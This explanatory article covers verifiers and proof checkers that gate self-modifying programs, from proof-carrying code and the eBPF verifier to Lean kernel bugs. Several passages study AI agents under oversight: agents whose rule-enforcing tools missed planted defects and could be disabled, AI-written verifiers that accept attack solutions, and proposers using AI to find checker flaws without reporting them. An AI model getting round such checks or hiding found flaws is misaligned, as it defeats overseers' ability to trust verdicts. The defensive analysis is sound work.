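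A proposer who can't find a proof can't get a change approved, however safe it is, and some safe programs have no proof that the host would accept. The proposer can sometimes avoid this problem by adding run-time checks. If it is hard to prove that an array index is always in range, the program can test the index before each read, and the proof then needs only the result of the test. The checks slow the program, but the proposer can choose where to put them.

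### One set of rules for every proposer

Policies can cover more than memory bounds. In another of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each have a tag and a data word, and a user's program may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Checking a proof for a seven-instruction program under this policy took 1.4 milliseconds. Necula's textbook chapter describes a policy that forbids a program from sending data over the network after it has read a local file. The generator keeps a record of earlier reads and sends as part of the formula, and each new send requires a proof that no read came before it. The record exists only in the logic, so the program doesn't have to maintain it while running.

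One unsound rule can undermine the guarantee for all programs, so designers have to redo the soundness proof whenever they change the rules. Necula admitted that he had chosen his arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more when he needed them. Adding axioms as needed is manageable with one host and a few programs, but proposers can send the same certified program to many hosts only if all those hosts adopt the same logic.

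A shared logic also limits which arguments a proposer can use. The host will reject a safe program if the published rules can't express why it is safe, even if its author can explain the reason clearly. Necula and Lee suggested letting a proposer send the host a new policy, which the host would accept if it determined that the policy implied some basic notion of safety. Necula's 1997 paper explains that this was difficult to determine because no general procedure was known for checking in LF that a proof about a whole set of rules is valid. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) describes a design that requires proofs from the basic axioms of mathematics, so that a proposer can introduce a new type system and prove it sound as part of the certificate.

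## How false rejections are counted and reduced

With proof-carrying code, a proposer whose safe program is rejected can look for a better proof. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier doesn't accept proofs, so it rejects any program it can't establish is safe from the instructions alone. The developer then has to rewrite code that may already have been safe.

Counting false rejections requires separate evidence that the rejected programs were safe. For *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects for changes that developers had made only to satisfy the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. Most often, in 27 cases, developers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's size limits. In 22 cases they got the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier could analyze, and in 15 they helped the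 verifier track a value. These counts show the extra work that false rejections caused developers, but they can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate because nobody recorded how many safe programs passed at the first attempt or how many developers gave up.

### How the eBPF verifier loses information

The eBPF verifier goes through a program one instruction at a time and records what each register might contain. It keeps five records per register, according to *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues. Four are ranges, one for each way of reading the contents as a signed or unsigned 32-bit or 64-bit number. The fifth lists which bits are known. For example, if the high bit of a two-bit value is known to be 1 and the low bit is unknown, the value is 2 or 3. After each instruction, the verifier uses the known bits to narrow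 the ranges and the ranges to determine more bits.

These records can describe only some sets of values. A range can't have a hole in it, so if a register can hold any value from 0 to 255 except 6, its range is still 0 to 255. The list of known bits can't show that two unknown bits are always equal. Each record also describes only one register, so the range analysis described earlier could not use the fact that x + y was always 63.

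Computing even one new range can be difficult. Shachnai and colleagues give the example of a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. If x is between 142 and 145 and y is between 13 and 15, the possible results are 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Trying only the smallest and largest values of x and y gives a range of 1 to 14, which leaves out 0 and 15. A verifier that relied on this range could approve an unsafe memory access. The correct range, 0 to 15, includes ten values that never occur, and any of them could cause a false rejection.

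The verifier also refuses to process more than a million instructions, as Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*. It follows each side of a branch separately and counts an instruction each time it processes it, so a short program can exceed the limit. For example, if the verifier follows a 20-instruction loop for 60,000 rounds, it processes 1.2 million instructions. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026) describes unfinished work by the kernel developer Eduard Zingerman on handling such loops better.

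### A value that can only be 0 or −134

In November 2025, Sun sent the kernel developers a set of patches, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, along with a small program that the verifier wrongly rejects. In the table, w1 is the lower half of register r1. The last two columns describe w1 after each instruction if the program doesn't jump.

| Line | Instruction | Values that can occur | What the verifier records |
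|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put a random 32-bit number in w1 | any | any |
| 2 | fill w1 with copies of its sign bit | 0 or −1 | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | AND w1 with −134 | 0 or −134 | any number with 1s only where −134 has them |
| 4 | if w1 > −1, jump to line 7 | −134 | any negative number of that kind |
| 5 | if w1 ≠ −136, jump to line 7 | none | −136 |
| 6 | copy r2 into r1 | never runs | error, because r2 has no value |
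| 7 | return 0 | | |

After line 2, the recorded range is exact. The verifier then computes the AND from the known bits, but none of the 32 bits is known yet, and the record can't represent that they are all equal. After line 3, the three bits that are 0 in −134 are known to be 0, and the other 29 are unknown.

In binary, −134 ends in 01111010 and −136 ends in 01111000, and all their earlier bits are 1. They differ in one bit, which is among the 29, so the record allows −136. By the end of line 4, the record allows about 268 million values, although only −134 is possible. The verifier therefore follows the impossible path to line 6, finds a read from a register that nothing has written to, and rejects the program.

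The narrowest range that covers both 0 and −134 would have excluded −136, so a better AND operation could fix this case. Sun proposed a remedy that doesn't require a better operation for each case.

### Asking for a proof of the missing fact

The patches come from a framework that Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2025. When the verifier reaches a check that it can't pass, it pauses instead of rejecting the program:

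1. It goes back along the path to the instructions that produced the relevant value.
2. It records what those instructions compute as an exact formula, with no ranges or other approximations.
3. It states a fact that would allow it to continue.
4. A solver outside the kernel searches for a proof of that fact.
5. The kernel checks the proof and resumes where it stopped.

In the example, let s be the random number and t the result of lines 2 and 3. The kernel requested a proof that no s makes both t ≤ −1 and t = −136 true. The solver cvc5 produced a 715-step proof of 17,244 bytes. Once the kernel had checked it, the verifier dropped the impossible path and accepted the program.

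This applies the original proof-carrying scheme only to the facts that the verifier can't establish itself. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules. Sun argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because people can add or check one rule without understanding the others. But the kernel still has to build the formula correctly.

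In tests, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected when it used the framework. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

### How the 512 programs were chosen

Sun found the false rejections by compiling the same source code with different compiler settings. If the verifier accepts one build and rejects another, the rejected build is probably safe too, since both are translations of the same program. This is good evidence but not proof, because a compiler bug could make one build unsafe. The 403 accepted programs now also have proofs for the points where the verifier had been stuck, but the evidence for the other 109 is still indirect.

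Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain the kernel's eBPF code, asked why Sun had reported on 512 files when his collection contained about 1,500. Starovoitov had tried to sort the failures and found many of them similar. Sun replied that he had removed duplicates from the 1,588 files, counting two builds as different if the verifier processed a different number of instructions or recorded a different number of states. Builds that differ in this way can still fail for the same reason, and Sun agreed that many of the causes were alike. The 79% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of false rejections the framework would prevent in ordinary use. The method would also miss safe programs that the verifier rejects under every compiler setting.

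Starovoitov also asked what gaps the framework filled beyond the three in the SOSP paper. Sun pointed mainly to relationships between registers. In one program, r1 holds a copy of the lower half of r8, and the program checks that r1 is at most 499. Nearly a hundred instructions later, it uses the last nine bits of r8 as a position in a 501-byte table. The check ensures that this position is at most 499, but the verifier doesn't apply the check to r8, so it computes a range of 0 to 511 and rejects the program.

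Another of his examples shows how easily a person can misjudge a rejection. The program subtracts 4 from a number between 0 and 255 and continues past a branch only if the result is at least 2. Sun concluded that the original number must be at least 6, which would make a later path for 0 impossible. But the comparison is unsigned, and 0 − 4 wraps round to 4,294,967,292, so 0 also passes. The instructions he quoted therefore don't rule out 0, though other parts of the program may.

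Starovoitov described his message as "not a review yet", and the kernel does not appear to have adopted the framework since then. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for an October 2026 conference, states that the kernel's verifier still both finds and checks its own proofs, and lists the framework as earlier research.

Fink and his colleagues want to move all the searching out of the kernel, as in the original proof-carrying scheme. At present, a compiler that has worked out why a loop is safe doesn't normally pass this information on, so the verifier has to reconstruct it. Their prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. *VEP* (2025) describes a similar design in which programmers annotate their source code. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) describes a tool that infers the certificates automatically,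 though people can add annotations when it fails.

Kernel developers have meanwhile made false rejections easier to fix by improving the verifier's error messages, though this doesn't raise the acceptance rate for first attempts. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied 235 rejections and found that error messages show where the verifier stopped, not where it lost the fact it needed. In the table example, those two places were almost a hundred instructions apart. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*, Linux merged a redesign in August 2026 that adds the events leading up to each error to its message.

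### More precise analysis

Making the verifier's own calculations more precise can also reduce false rejections, as Shachnai and colleagues did for multiplication. Whenever either number could be negative, the old operation allowed the result to be any 64-bit number, even if one number was between 0 and 5 and the other between −2 and 2. The new operation, which Linux has adopted, gives a range of −10 to 10 for that example and discards the ranges only if the multiplication might overflow.

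A new operation can be better for some inputs and worse for others, so the researchers use a solver to prove that it never gives a wider result than the old one. An improvement may also be useless in practice if the inputs that benefit from it never arise in a real program, so they also search for a program of up to four instructions on which the verifier gets a narrower result than before. They checked five improvements this way, including their own, and found such a program for each.

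The work goes one operation at a time, and each new operation adds code that must be sound. To check this, the same group built Agni, a tool that translates the kernel's source code into logic and tries to prove that the recorded values always cover the real ones. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* reports that Linux now runs Agni in its automatic testing. Better arithmetic also doesn't help when the missing fact relates two registers, as in the table example.

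Designers can remove far more false rejections if they know what kind of program to expect. Astrée is an analyser for control software that repeats the same cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs, as in aircraft. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Bruno Blanchet, Patrick Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes how they adapted a general analyser to such programs. On a program of about 132,000 lines, the original analyser raised 1,200 false alarms. The adapted one raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program.

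Many of the improvements came from recording facts that ranges can't express. Control software often contains digital filters, which compute each output from a new input and the previous two outputs. If an analyser keeps only a range for each output, the range can grow on every cycle even though the real output stays within limits. Astrée can record that the last two outputs, plotted as a point, always lie inside a certain ellipse, which limits how large the output can get. It can also record limits on the sum or difference of two variables, which would have been enough to approve the read of entry x + y.

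A fully automatic gate has to reject a program with even one alarm, so it would still reject the program after its alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, though engineers could inspect those 11 by hand. Later in 2003, Astrée's developers reported that it had analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 without a single alarm. Such results depend on the program belonging to the family the analyser was built for. A self-modifying system whose changes all follow a known pattern could use an analyser like this, but changes of a new kind would probably cause false alarms again.

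### Languages that produce only acceptable programs

Designers can also adapt the programs to the verifier. Developers already do this by hand, sometimes with considerable effort. Jia and colleagues describe BMC, which speeds up a data cache by answering requests inside the kernel. BMC needed only two eBPF programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven to stay within the verifier's limits. Many eBPF programs also pass verification only at one level of compiler optimisation.

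In *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) argue for small languages for particular tasks, such as measuring performance, whose compilers turn every valid program into code that the verifier accepts. A compiler could generate candidates until one passes, but there may be too many to try. It could also use a model of the verifier, but an approximate model will sometimes be wrong and an exact one is too slow to use.

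Their own proposal relies on the fact that only part of a task has to run inside the kernel. Suppose an engineer wants to know the longest time that each kind of system call took during the last second. One tiny eBPF program can report the start of every call and another the end. An ordinary program outside the kernel, which the verifier doesn't restrict, matches each start with its end and finds the longest time for each kind of call. A language has only a limited number of such basic operations, so its designers can test all of them against the verifier in advance.

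Sending every event out of the kernel is slow, so a practical compiler has to move as much work as possible back into the kernel without causing a rejection. Solleza and colleagues leave how best to do this as an open problem, though their early tests suggest that the compiled programs can perform about as well as programs that experts optimise by hand. Making the guarantee would also require removing features from some languages. Syrup, a scheduling language, could no longer let programmers manipulate memory addresses freely.

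### Stopping forbidden steps at run time

A program can also include checks that stop it just before it does something forbidden. Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, replaces the eBPF verifier with the programming language Rust and a small amount of run-time checking. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, where the compiler prevents most memory errors and inserts checks for the rest, such as whether an array index is in range. Rex itself monitors how much kernel stack an extension uses and stops any extension that runs too long. If a check fails, Rex releases whatever the extension was holding, such as locks.

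With Rex, an extension no longer needs to be simple enough for the verifier to analyze, and in the researchers' tests Rex extensions ran about as fast as eBPF ones. But the kernel's safety now depends on the Rust compiler, which is much larger than a proof checker. Some errors that the verifier would have caught before the extension started now appear only while it is running, when stopping it may interrupt useful work.

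The general principle applies to any policy that forbids certain steps. Suppose a monitor examines each step of a program just before it happens and stops the program if the step is forbidden. Then:

- The monitored program never takes a forbidden step, whatever the original program would have done.
- If the original program would never have taken one, the monitor never intervenes, and the program does exactly what it did before, only more slowly.

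A gate can therefore approve every program if it adds the monitor first. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no verifier is both sound and complete, because the gate doesn't determine whether the original program was safe. For example, the program q from the earlier proof deletes the audit log if the verifier approves it. The gate can safely approve the monitored version of q because the monitor blocks the deletion.

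In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only policies where every violation happens at a definite step. This excludes several important kinds of policy.

Some policies require something to happen eventually, such as a scheduler giving every task a turn. No single step breaks this rule, because the neglected task could always run next. Setting a deadline of one second makes the violation detectable, but stopping the scheduler at the deadline doesn't give the task its turn, so something else has to take over. If a scheduler loaded through sched_ext lets a task that is ready to run stall for too long, the Linux kernel removes that scheduler and restores the default one.

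Other policies compare different runs of a program. Suppose a program must not reveal anything about a password. One program always prints "no", and another prints "yes" if the password starts with A and "no" otherwise. When the password starts with B, both print "no" and their runs can look the same from outside, but only the first program is safe. A monitor that judges only by outputs must allow both runs or block both. Looking inside the program can help, but a monitor that blocks every output that might depend on the password will also interfere with some safe programs.

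Stopping a program can also cause harm. If a payment program takes money from one account and must add it to another, halting it between the two steps loses the money. The monitor then needs a safe fallback, such as undoing the first step or completing the second.

### Exceptions that bypass the verifier

When a verifier rejects useful changes, its operators may be tempted to let some of them bypass it. In Linux, loadable kernel modules extend the kernel without going through the eBPF verifier. Jia and colleagues point out that a simple programming error in a module can crash the whole machine. Solleza and colleagues mention two tools, one for tracing and one for controlling network traffic, whose bugs can crash the kernel because they rely on modules or similar unverified code.

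Approving a rejected change as an exception is especially dangerous because a sound verifier rejects every unsafe change. In the earlier example with 900 safe and 100 unsafe changes, the verifier approved 500 safe ones and rejected the rest. One in five of the rejected changes is therefore unsafe, compared with one in ten of the original proposals. If operators approved 50 of the rejected changes at random, they would let in about 10 unsafe ones.

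Suppose the test suite is used to decide which of the changes rejected by the verifier to let through. On the full set of proposals, the test suite approved 5 unsafe changes. The sound verifier rejected all 5, so they all go to the test suite, which approves them again. The combined gate therefore makes as many false approvals as the test suite alone. Adding the verifier reduces the number of changes that need testing but does not make the system safer.

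The remedies described earlier don't have this problem if they are built correctly. A better proof, a more precise analysis or a rewritten program gives the verifier good reason to approve a change. A run-time monitor makes the change safe before it goes in. An exception allows the same change without anyone having shown that it is safe. A hostile proposer also has an incentive to write changes that look safe but are hard to verify, so that they end up in the exception queue.

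Operators may still need to make exceptions for urgent repairs that the verifier has not approved. They can limit the damage such a repair could do by running it under a monitor or by denying it access to the verifier and the backups. But the system's guarantee then covers only what these restrictions enforce.

### Verifiers that reject everything

False rejections can come from a badly written verifier as well as from soundness. Such a verifier can reject most safe changes and still approve unsafe ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) studies this problem in verifiers that AI agents write. Some self-improving systems use these verifiers to choose their own training data, so a faulty one could keep excluding good solutions or rewarding bad ones.

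The agents received the instructions for a task, such as fixing a bug or handling a customer's request, and wrote a program to judge whether any proposed solution was correct. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases. The test cases include several correct solutions to most tasks, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

The verifiers from all 19 models were better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21% and 70% of correct solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, wrote verifiers that accepted only 67% of correct solutions and were still unsound, because they accepted 7% of the deliberate attacks.

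In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Tests that used only incorrect solutions would not reveal this fault.

The researchers examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why they rejected correct solutions. One, for a banking task, used a list of permitted operations, but the agent had left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. Another had to recognise three office items by keyword, but its list didn't include headphones, so it counted only two items and also rejected all nine correct solutions.

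The agents had tested these verifiers before submitting them. In eight cases, the verifier passed its tests because the agent had tried only solutions that satisfied its own mistaken assumptions. For instance, a verifier for a software repair had a rule against editing certain files, although the task allowed those edits. The agent's sample repair edited a different file, so the test didn't trigger the rule. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Tests with incorrect repairs would not have revealed it either, because the verifier should reject those even without the rule. In the other eight cases, the agent never got a correct solution accepted but submitted the verifier anyway. Yin and colleagues picked these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

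Giving the model more time to reason helped little. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 63 more correct solutions at a higher reasoning setting, but they made 128 new false approvals and corrected only 3 old ones. In Sun and Su's framework, by contrast, each newly accepted program comes with a proof of the fact the verifier had lacked.

Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a verifier to a task requirement, then testing the condition with a correct solution that differs in some way the task allows. For the software repair, that would mean trying a correct fix in one of the files the verifier had wrongly protected. They have not yet measured how many false rejections this would prevent.

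## The trusted computing base: what must be correct for the verdict to hold

Designers prove soundness about a design, but a running program gives the verdict. If the program departs from the design, it can approve an unsafe change even though the proof about the design is correct. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a gate that checks proofs, it includes:

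- the axioms and rules of the logic;
- the policy as written, including any description of how the processor behaves;
- the program that reads the change and checks the proof;
- the code that reports the verdict and installs the change, which must install exactly the file that the checker examined;
- the compiler, libraries and operating system that the checker needs to run;
- the hardware.

The design rule is to keep this list short by moving everything complicated outside it. Searching for proofs, optimising code and guessing loop invariants all take large programs, but a small program can check the results. A fault in the large programs then causes only a false rejection.

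Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of moving work out of a checker. A solver has to show that no values of x and y satisfy four conditions: (1) x or y, (2) x or not y, (3) not x or y, (4) not x or not y. Its proof first concludes from conditions 1 and 2 that x must be true, then shows that conditions 3 and 4 contradict each other. In an older proof format, each step states only its conclusion, so the checker has to search for the conditions that support it. In the newer LRAT format, each step also lists those conditions in the order it uses them. The checker then only has to follow the list, so it can be small enough to prove correct.

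### How small the trusted part can be

Necula's first proof checker was only five pages long, but his scheme also relied on the verification-condition generator, which turns a program into the formula that the proposer must prove. According to Appel, the generator in a later commercial version had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator could produce the wrong formula, and a valid proof of that formula could let unsafe code through. The host also had to trust rules about data types. People had proved such rules sound on paper, sometimes for a simplified version of the real system.

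Appel's foundational proof-carrying code removes both the generator and the built-in typing rules. The host instead supplies a definition of the processor, which states how each instruction changes the registers and memory. A load instruction, for example, copies a word from memory into one register and leaves everything else as it was. The definition adds that the program must have permission to read the address. If it doesn't, the definition gives no next state. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state:

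safe(s) means: for every state s′ that the machine can reach from s, there is a state s″ that follows s′

Necula and Lee used a similar abstract machine, but only in their own argument that the generator was sound. In Appel's version, the proposer must prove this statement about the program itself.

Appel makes typing rules part of the proposer's proof. Under one such rule, if an address x points to a pair of values with types τ₁ and τ₂, then the word at x has type τ₁ and the next word has type τ₂. Earlier systems accepted this as a rule of the logic. Appel defines a type as a set of values, where a value is an address together with the contents of memory, so the rule becomes a lemma that follows from the definitions. The proposer sends a proof of the lemma along with the program. If the lemma is false, the checker rejects the proof, whereas a false built-in rule could have caused false approvals.

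The proofs are harder to construct. Appel and Amy Felty's first type definitions could not describe records whose fields change while the program runs. A proposer who relied on those definitions could not certify programs that use such records until someone found better ones.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues built a checker of this kind for the Sparc processor and counted fewer than 2,700 lines that a user would have to trust.

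| Part of the trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How the processor encodes instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Proof checker and program loader | under 835 |

More than two thirds of the code specifies what the proposer has to prove, and most of that describes the processor. An error in the description of one instruction could let an unsafe program through. Leaving an instruction out does not compromise soundness, because the checker then treats it as illegal and rejects any program that might execute it.

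Appel and colleagues also accepted larger proofs to keep the checker small. The compact proof format described earlier leaves out repeated formulas, and a checker needs extra code to put them back, so they didn't use it. They sent proofs as ready-made data structures, so the checker doesn't have to parse text. The checker uses no libraries, and a person could inspect it in machine language without trusting a compiler.

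For comparison, they report 50,000 to 200,000 lines of trusted code in several Java systems, and 36,000 in SpecialJ, a Java system that used conventional proof-carrying code. They call line counts a crude measure of how hard a program is to trust. They also cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have 12 such bugs and the 2,700-line checker about one. A carefully written proof checker probably has fewer bugs per line than an early browser, but it could still contain a mistake.

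### The kernel of a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle combine large tools that help people find proofs with a much smaller kernel. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects any invalid proof those tools produce.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares two common ways to separate the kernel from the rest of a proof assistant. In the first, only the kernel's functions can create an object of the type "theorem", though other code can call these functions in any order. In the second, the tools write out the whole proof as data, and the kernel checks it afterwards. Lean and Rocq use the second method, which also lets someone else write a separate program to check the same proof. The de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, independent checker can verify.

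A Lean 4 user relies on the kernel, the axioms, the statement of the theorem, and the software and hardware that run the kernel. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes the kernel as the only thing a user needs to trust, which is true in the sense that the user doesn't have to trust the tools that find proofs.

How much the axioms must guarantee depends on the policy. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that for a policy of the form "never reach a bad state", the axioms only need to be consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Suppose the axioms prove that an unsafe program is safe. Some run of the program then reaches a bad state after a finite number of steps. Following that run is a finite calculation, and any theory with basic arithmetic can prove the result of such a calculation. The axioms would then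 prove both that the program never reaches a bad state and that it does, so they would be inconsistent.

Policies of other kinds, such as one that requires every task to run eventually, can need more than consistency. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so proving it requires a stronger assumption. For Lean, that assumption is the usual axioms of set theory plus the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set, according to *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026). Few people who work on proof assistants doubt this assumption. The failures below came from programs that didn't do what their designers intended.

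### Unsound operations in the eBPF verifier

The Agni tool checks how the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier tracks the values in registers. When Nagarakatte and his colleagues ran it on 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, they found 27 previously unreported bugs. Kernel developers had since fixed all of them in patches written for other reasons.

Agni also found that six operations, the 64-bit and 32-bit versions of AND, OR and XOR, were unsound when considered separately. For some inputs, the ranges they computed left out values that could occur. No actual program could trigger these errors, because after every operation the verifier runs a shared clean-up step that compares its five records for a register and tightens them, and this step never passed on the inputs that would have caused these errors.

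The verifier's soundness therefore depended on code whose importance was easy to miss. Around version 6.3, developers began to make large changes to the clean-up step. The changes also made the combined code so complicated that Agni's checks, which had taken hours, ran for weeks without finishing. The researchers then corrected the six operations so that each was sound for every valid input, and the kernel developers accepted the corrections. This allowed Agni to check the operations and the clean-up step separately. A verifier is easier to change safely when each part is sound on its own than when some parts must correct errors made by others.

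Agni covers only how the verifier tracks values. Once the verifier has approved a program, another part of the kernel compiles it into machine code, and a bug in that compiler could make an approved program unsafe. Proof-carrying code avoids this risk because the proof is about the machine code itself.

### Eight false approvals that the tests missed

*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that removes redundant parts of games written in Scratch, a block-based programming language. An untrusted optimiser proposes each rewrite, and a trusted checker approves it only if the player would notice no difference. The checker works out every relevant fact for itself, and if it crashes, the system counts that as a rejection.

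The checker handles six kinds of rewrite and passed all 274 of its tests. An independent audit then found eight false approvals, which the auditors confirmed by running the games. In each case the checker had overlooked some way for the player to notice the change. For example, it let the optimiser delete an unused costume from a character. This renumbered the later costumes, and another character displayed the number. The tests had covered deleting costumes, but not a second character that reads their numbers.

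Si and Zhang corrected all eight errors and then ran a much larger test. They took rewrites the optimiser had proposed, added a second, undeclared edit to each, and gave the checker 4,278 of these variants. It rejected every one. If each variant had a 0.07% chance of passing, the checker would have had only about a 5% chance of rejecting them all.

But this campaign tested only the rule that a rewrite may contain nothing beyond the declared edit. The eight false approvals had come from other rules, about what a player can notice. Si and Zhang tested some of those in a smaller experiment, using a careless optimiser that ignored many of the ways a player might notice a change. On two sets of games, the checker rejected all 51 of the optimiser's rewrites that changed how a game behaved. With so few cases, the checker could still miss up to about 6% of such rewrites.

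Si and Zhang's trusted checker has 9,921 lines, nearly four times as many as Appel and colleagues needed. A certificate in their system only identifies the edit and doesn't prove anything about it, so the checker has to contain all the necessary knowledge of Scratch. Every new kind of rewrite adds more trusted code. Si and Zhang proved their central theorem in Lean about a mathematical model, but the checker that runs is a separate Python program. A mistake in translating the model into Python could therefore cause a false approval despite the proof.

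### Verified checkers with unverified surroundings

Philipp's system uses AI agents to write proof checkers and the proofs that those checkers are correct. The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines for Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, which state what the checkers must guarantee, but no person read the code or proofs. The agents could not edit a specification after its review, at least by the usual means.

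Philipp then tested the system with planted defects. The checkers rejected all 5 false proofs, and a validator rejected all 39 defects in the translation of programs into logic. The ordinary tools that kept the agents to the rules missed 14 of the 17 defects aimed at them. Philipp traced these misses to six gaps. One was in the protection of the specifications, and another was that nothing required anyone to run the validator. The code that printed the verdict was also outside the proof, so an altered version could report a rejected proof as verified.

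After repairs, the tools stopped all 17 defects, but Philipp notes that the repairs were designed for these specific attacks and might not stop a variation. The tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The system therefore protects against careless agents and some cheating ones, but not every hostile one.

Philipp's published list of everything users still have to trust covers about 15,000 lines of specifications, parsers, output code and rule-enforcing tools, plus existing compilers and the Isabelle kernel. Those lines are a small share of what the agents wrote, but still several times the size of Appel and colleagues' whole trusted base.

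Philipp also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. The checkers had accepted proofs that certain conditions contradict each other when they don't. One of the solvers, Sundance, misread its input and produced a correct proof about a different problem, and Philipp's own verified checker accepted that proof when he gave it the solver's version of the problem. As in proof-carrying code, the remedy is for the host to determine independently what the proof must establish.

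### Kernel bugs in 2026

A soundness bug in a proof assistant's kernel is especially serious because a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept a contradiction can get it to accept a certificate for any change. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". Between July and September 2026, people and AI systems found several in Lean.

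In July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The flaw did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

A second bug did affect that procedure. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Lean's notes explain that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and that a single false proof could exploit both. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug, according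 to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The September release fixed three soundness problems that AI systems had helped find, and Lean's developers added further defensive checks to the kernel. Earlier that month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown Lean accepting a very short, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a text-handling function outside the kernel. A correct kernel is therefore not enough if other code in the system can affect what the user sees as a checked proof.

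Machine Logic mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusual in having them. The recent reports may be due more to better searching than to worse kernels, but a proposer could use the same AI systems to find flaws without reporting them.

### Using more than one checker

One way to guard against a faulty proof checker is to run several independently written ones and approve a change only if all of them accept its proof. A false approval then requires a fault in every checker. The Lean project lists four such checkers, including its own kernel, and Lean's developers note that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single one would catch alone.

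Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws were independent, the chance that both checkers had one would be only 0.01%. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and both checkers may follow the same faulty specification. For most of his proof formats, Philipp has two checkers, written by separate agents and built with different compilers. He warns that this does not make the checkers' errors independent, because nearly all the agents use the same language model.

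In the Collatz case, one file exploited both flaws, even though they were unrelated. A second checker protects well against accidental errors, but an attacker who knows a flaw in each checker may be able to exploit both in one file.

Extra checkers can also cause more false rejections. If two checkers each reject 1% of valid proofs, a gate that requires both to accept rejects up to 2%. Lean's developers treat false rejections as the lesser problem. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, they rank checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject.

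### Proving the checker correct

Programmers can also prove that a checker approves only valid proofs, and the checker can still be fast. On one processor thread, Philipp's verified checker for LRAT proofs was about as fast as the fastest unverified one. On eight threads, it took 38% as long.

However, such a proof covers only the code it is about. Philipp made six altered versions of his checkers that reported the wrong verdict, and all six still passed verification because the proof did not cover the lines that choose what to print. After he extended the proof to cover that choice, all six failed verification. The proof still does not cover the last few instructions, which put the words on the screen.

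The compiler can introduce errors too. An older checker, cake_lpr, is proved correct down to its machine code because its compiler is also proved correct. In Philipp's tests, it was about eight times slower than his checker, which relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. For a gate that examines one self-modification at a time, the extra time may matter less than the smaller trusted base.

### Looking for false approvals

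Users usually complain about a false rejection because it blocks their work, but a false approval may go unnoticed until it causes harm, so someone has to look for it. Ordinary tests are a poor way to find one, since whoever overlooked a case in the checker will probably overlook it in the tests too. The audit of the Scratch checker worked because outsiders examined the six kinds of rewrite together and tried to get a harmful one approved.

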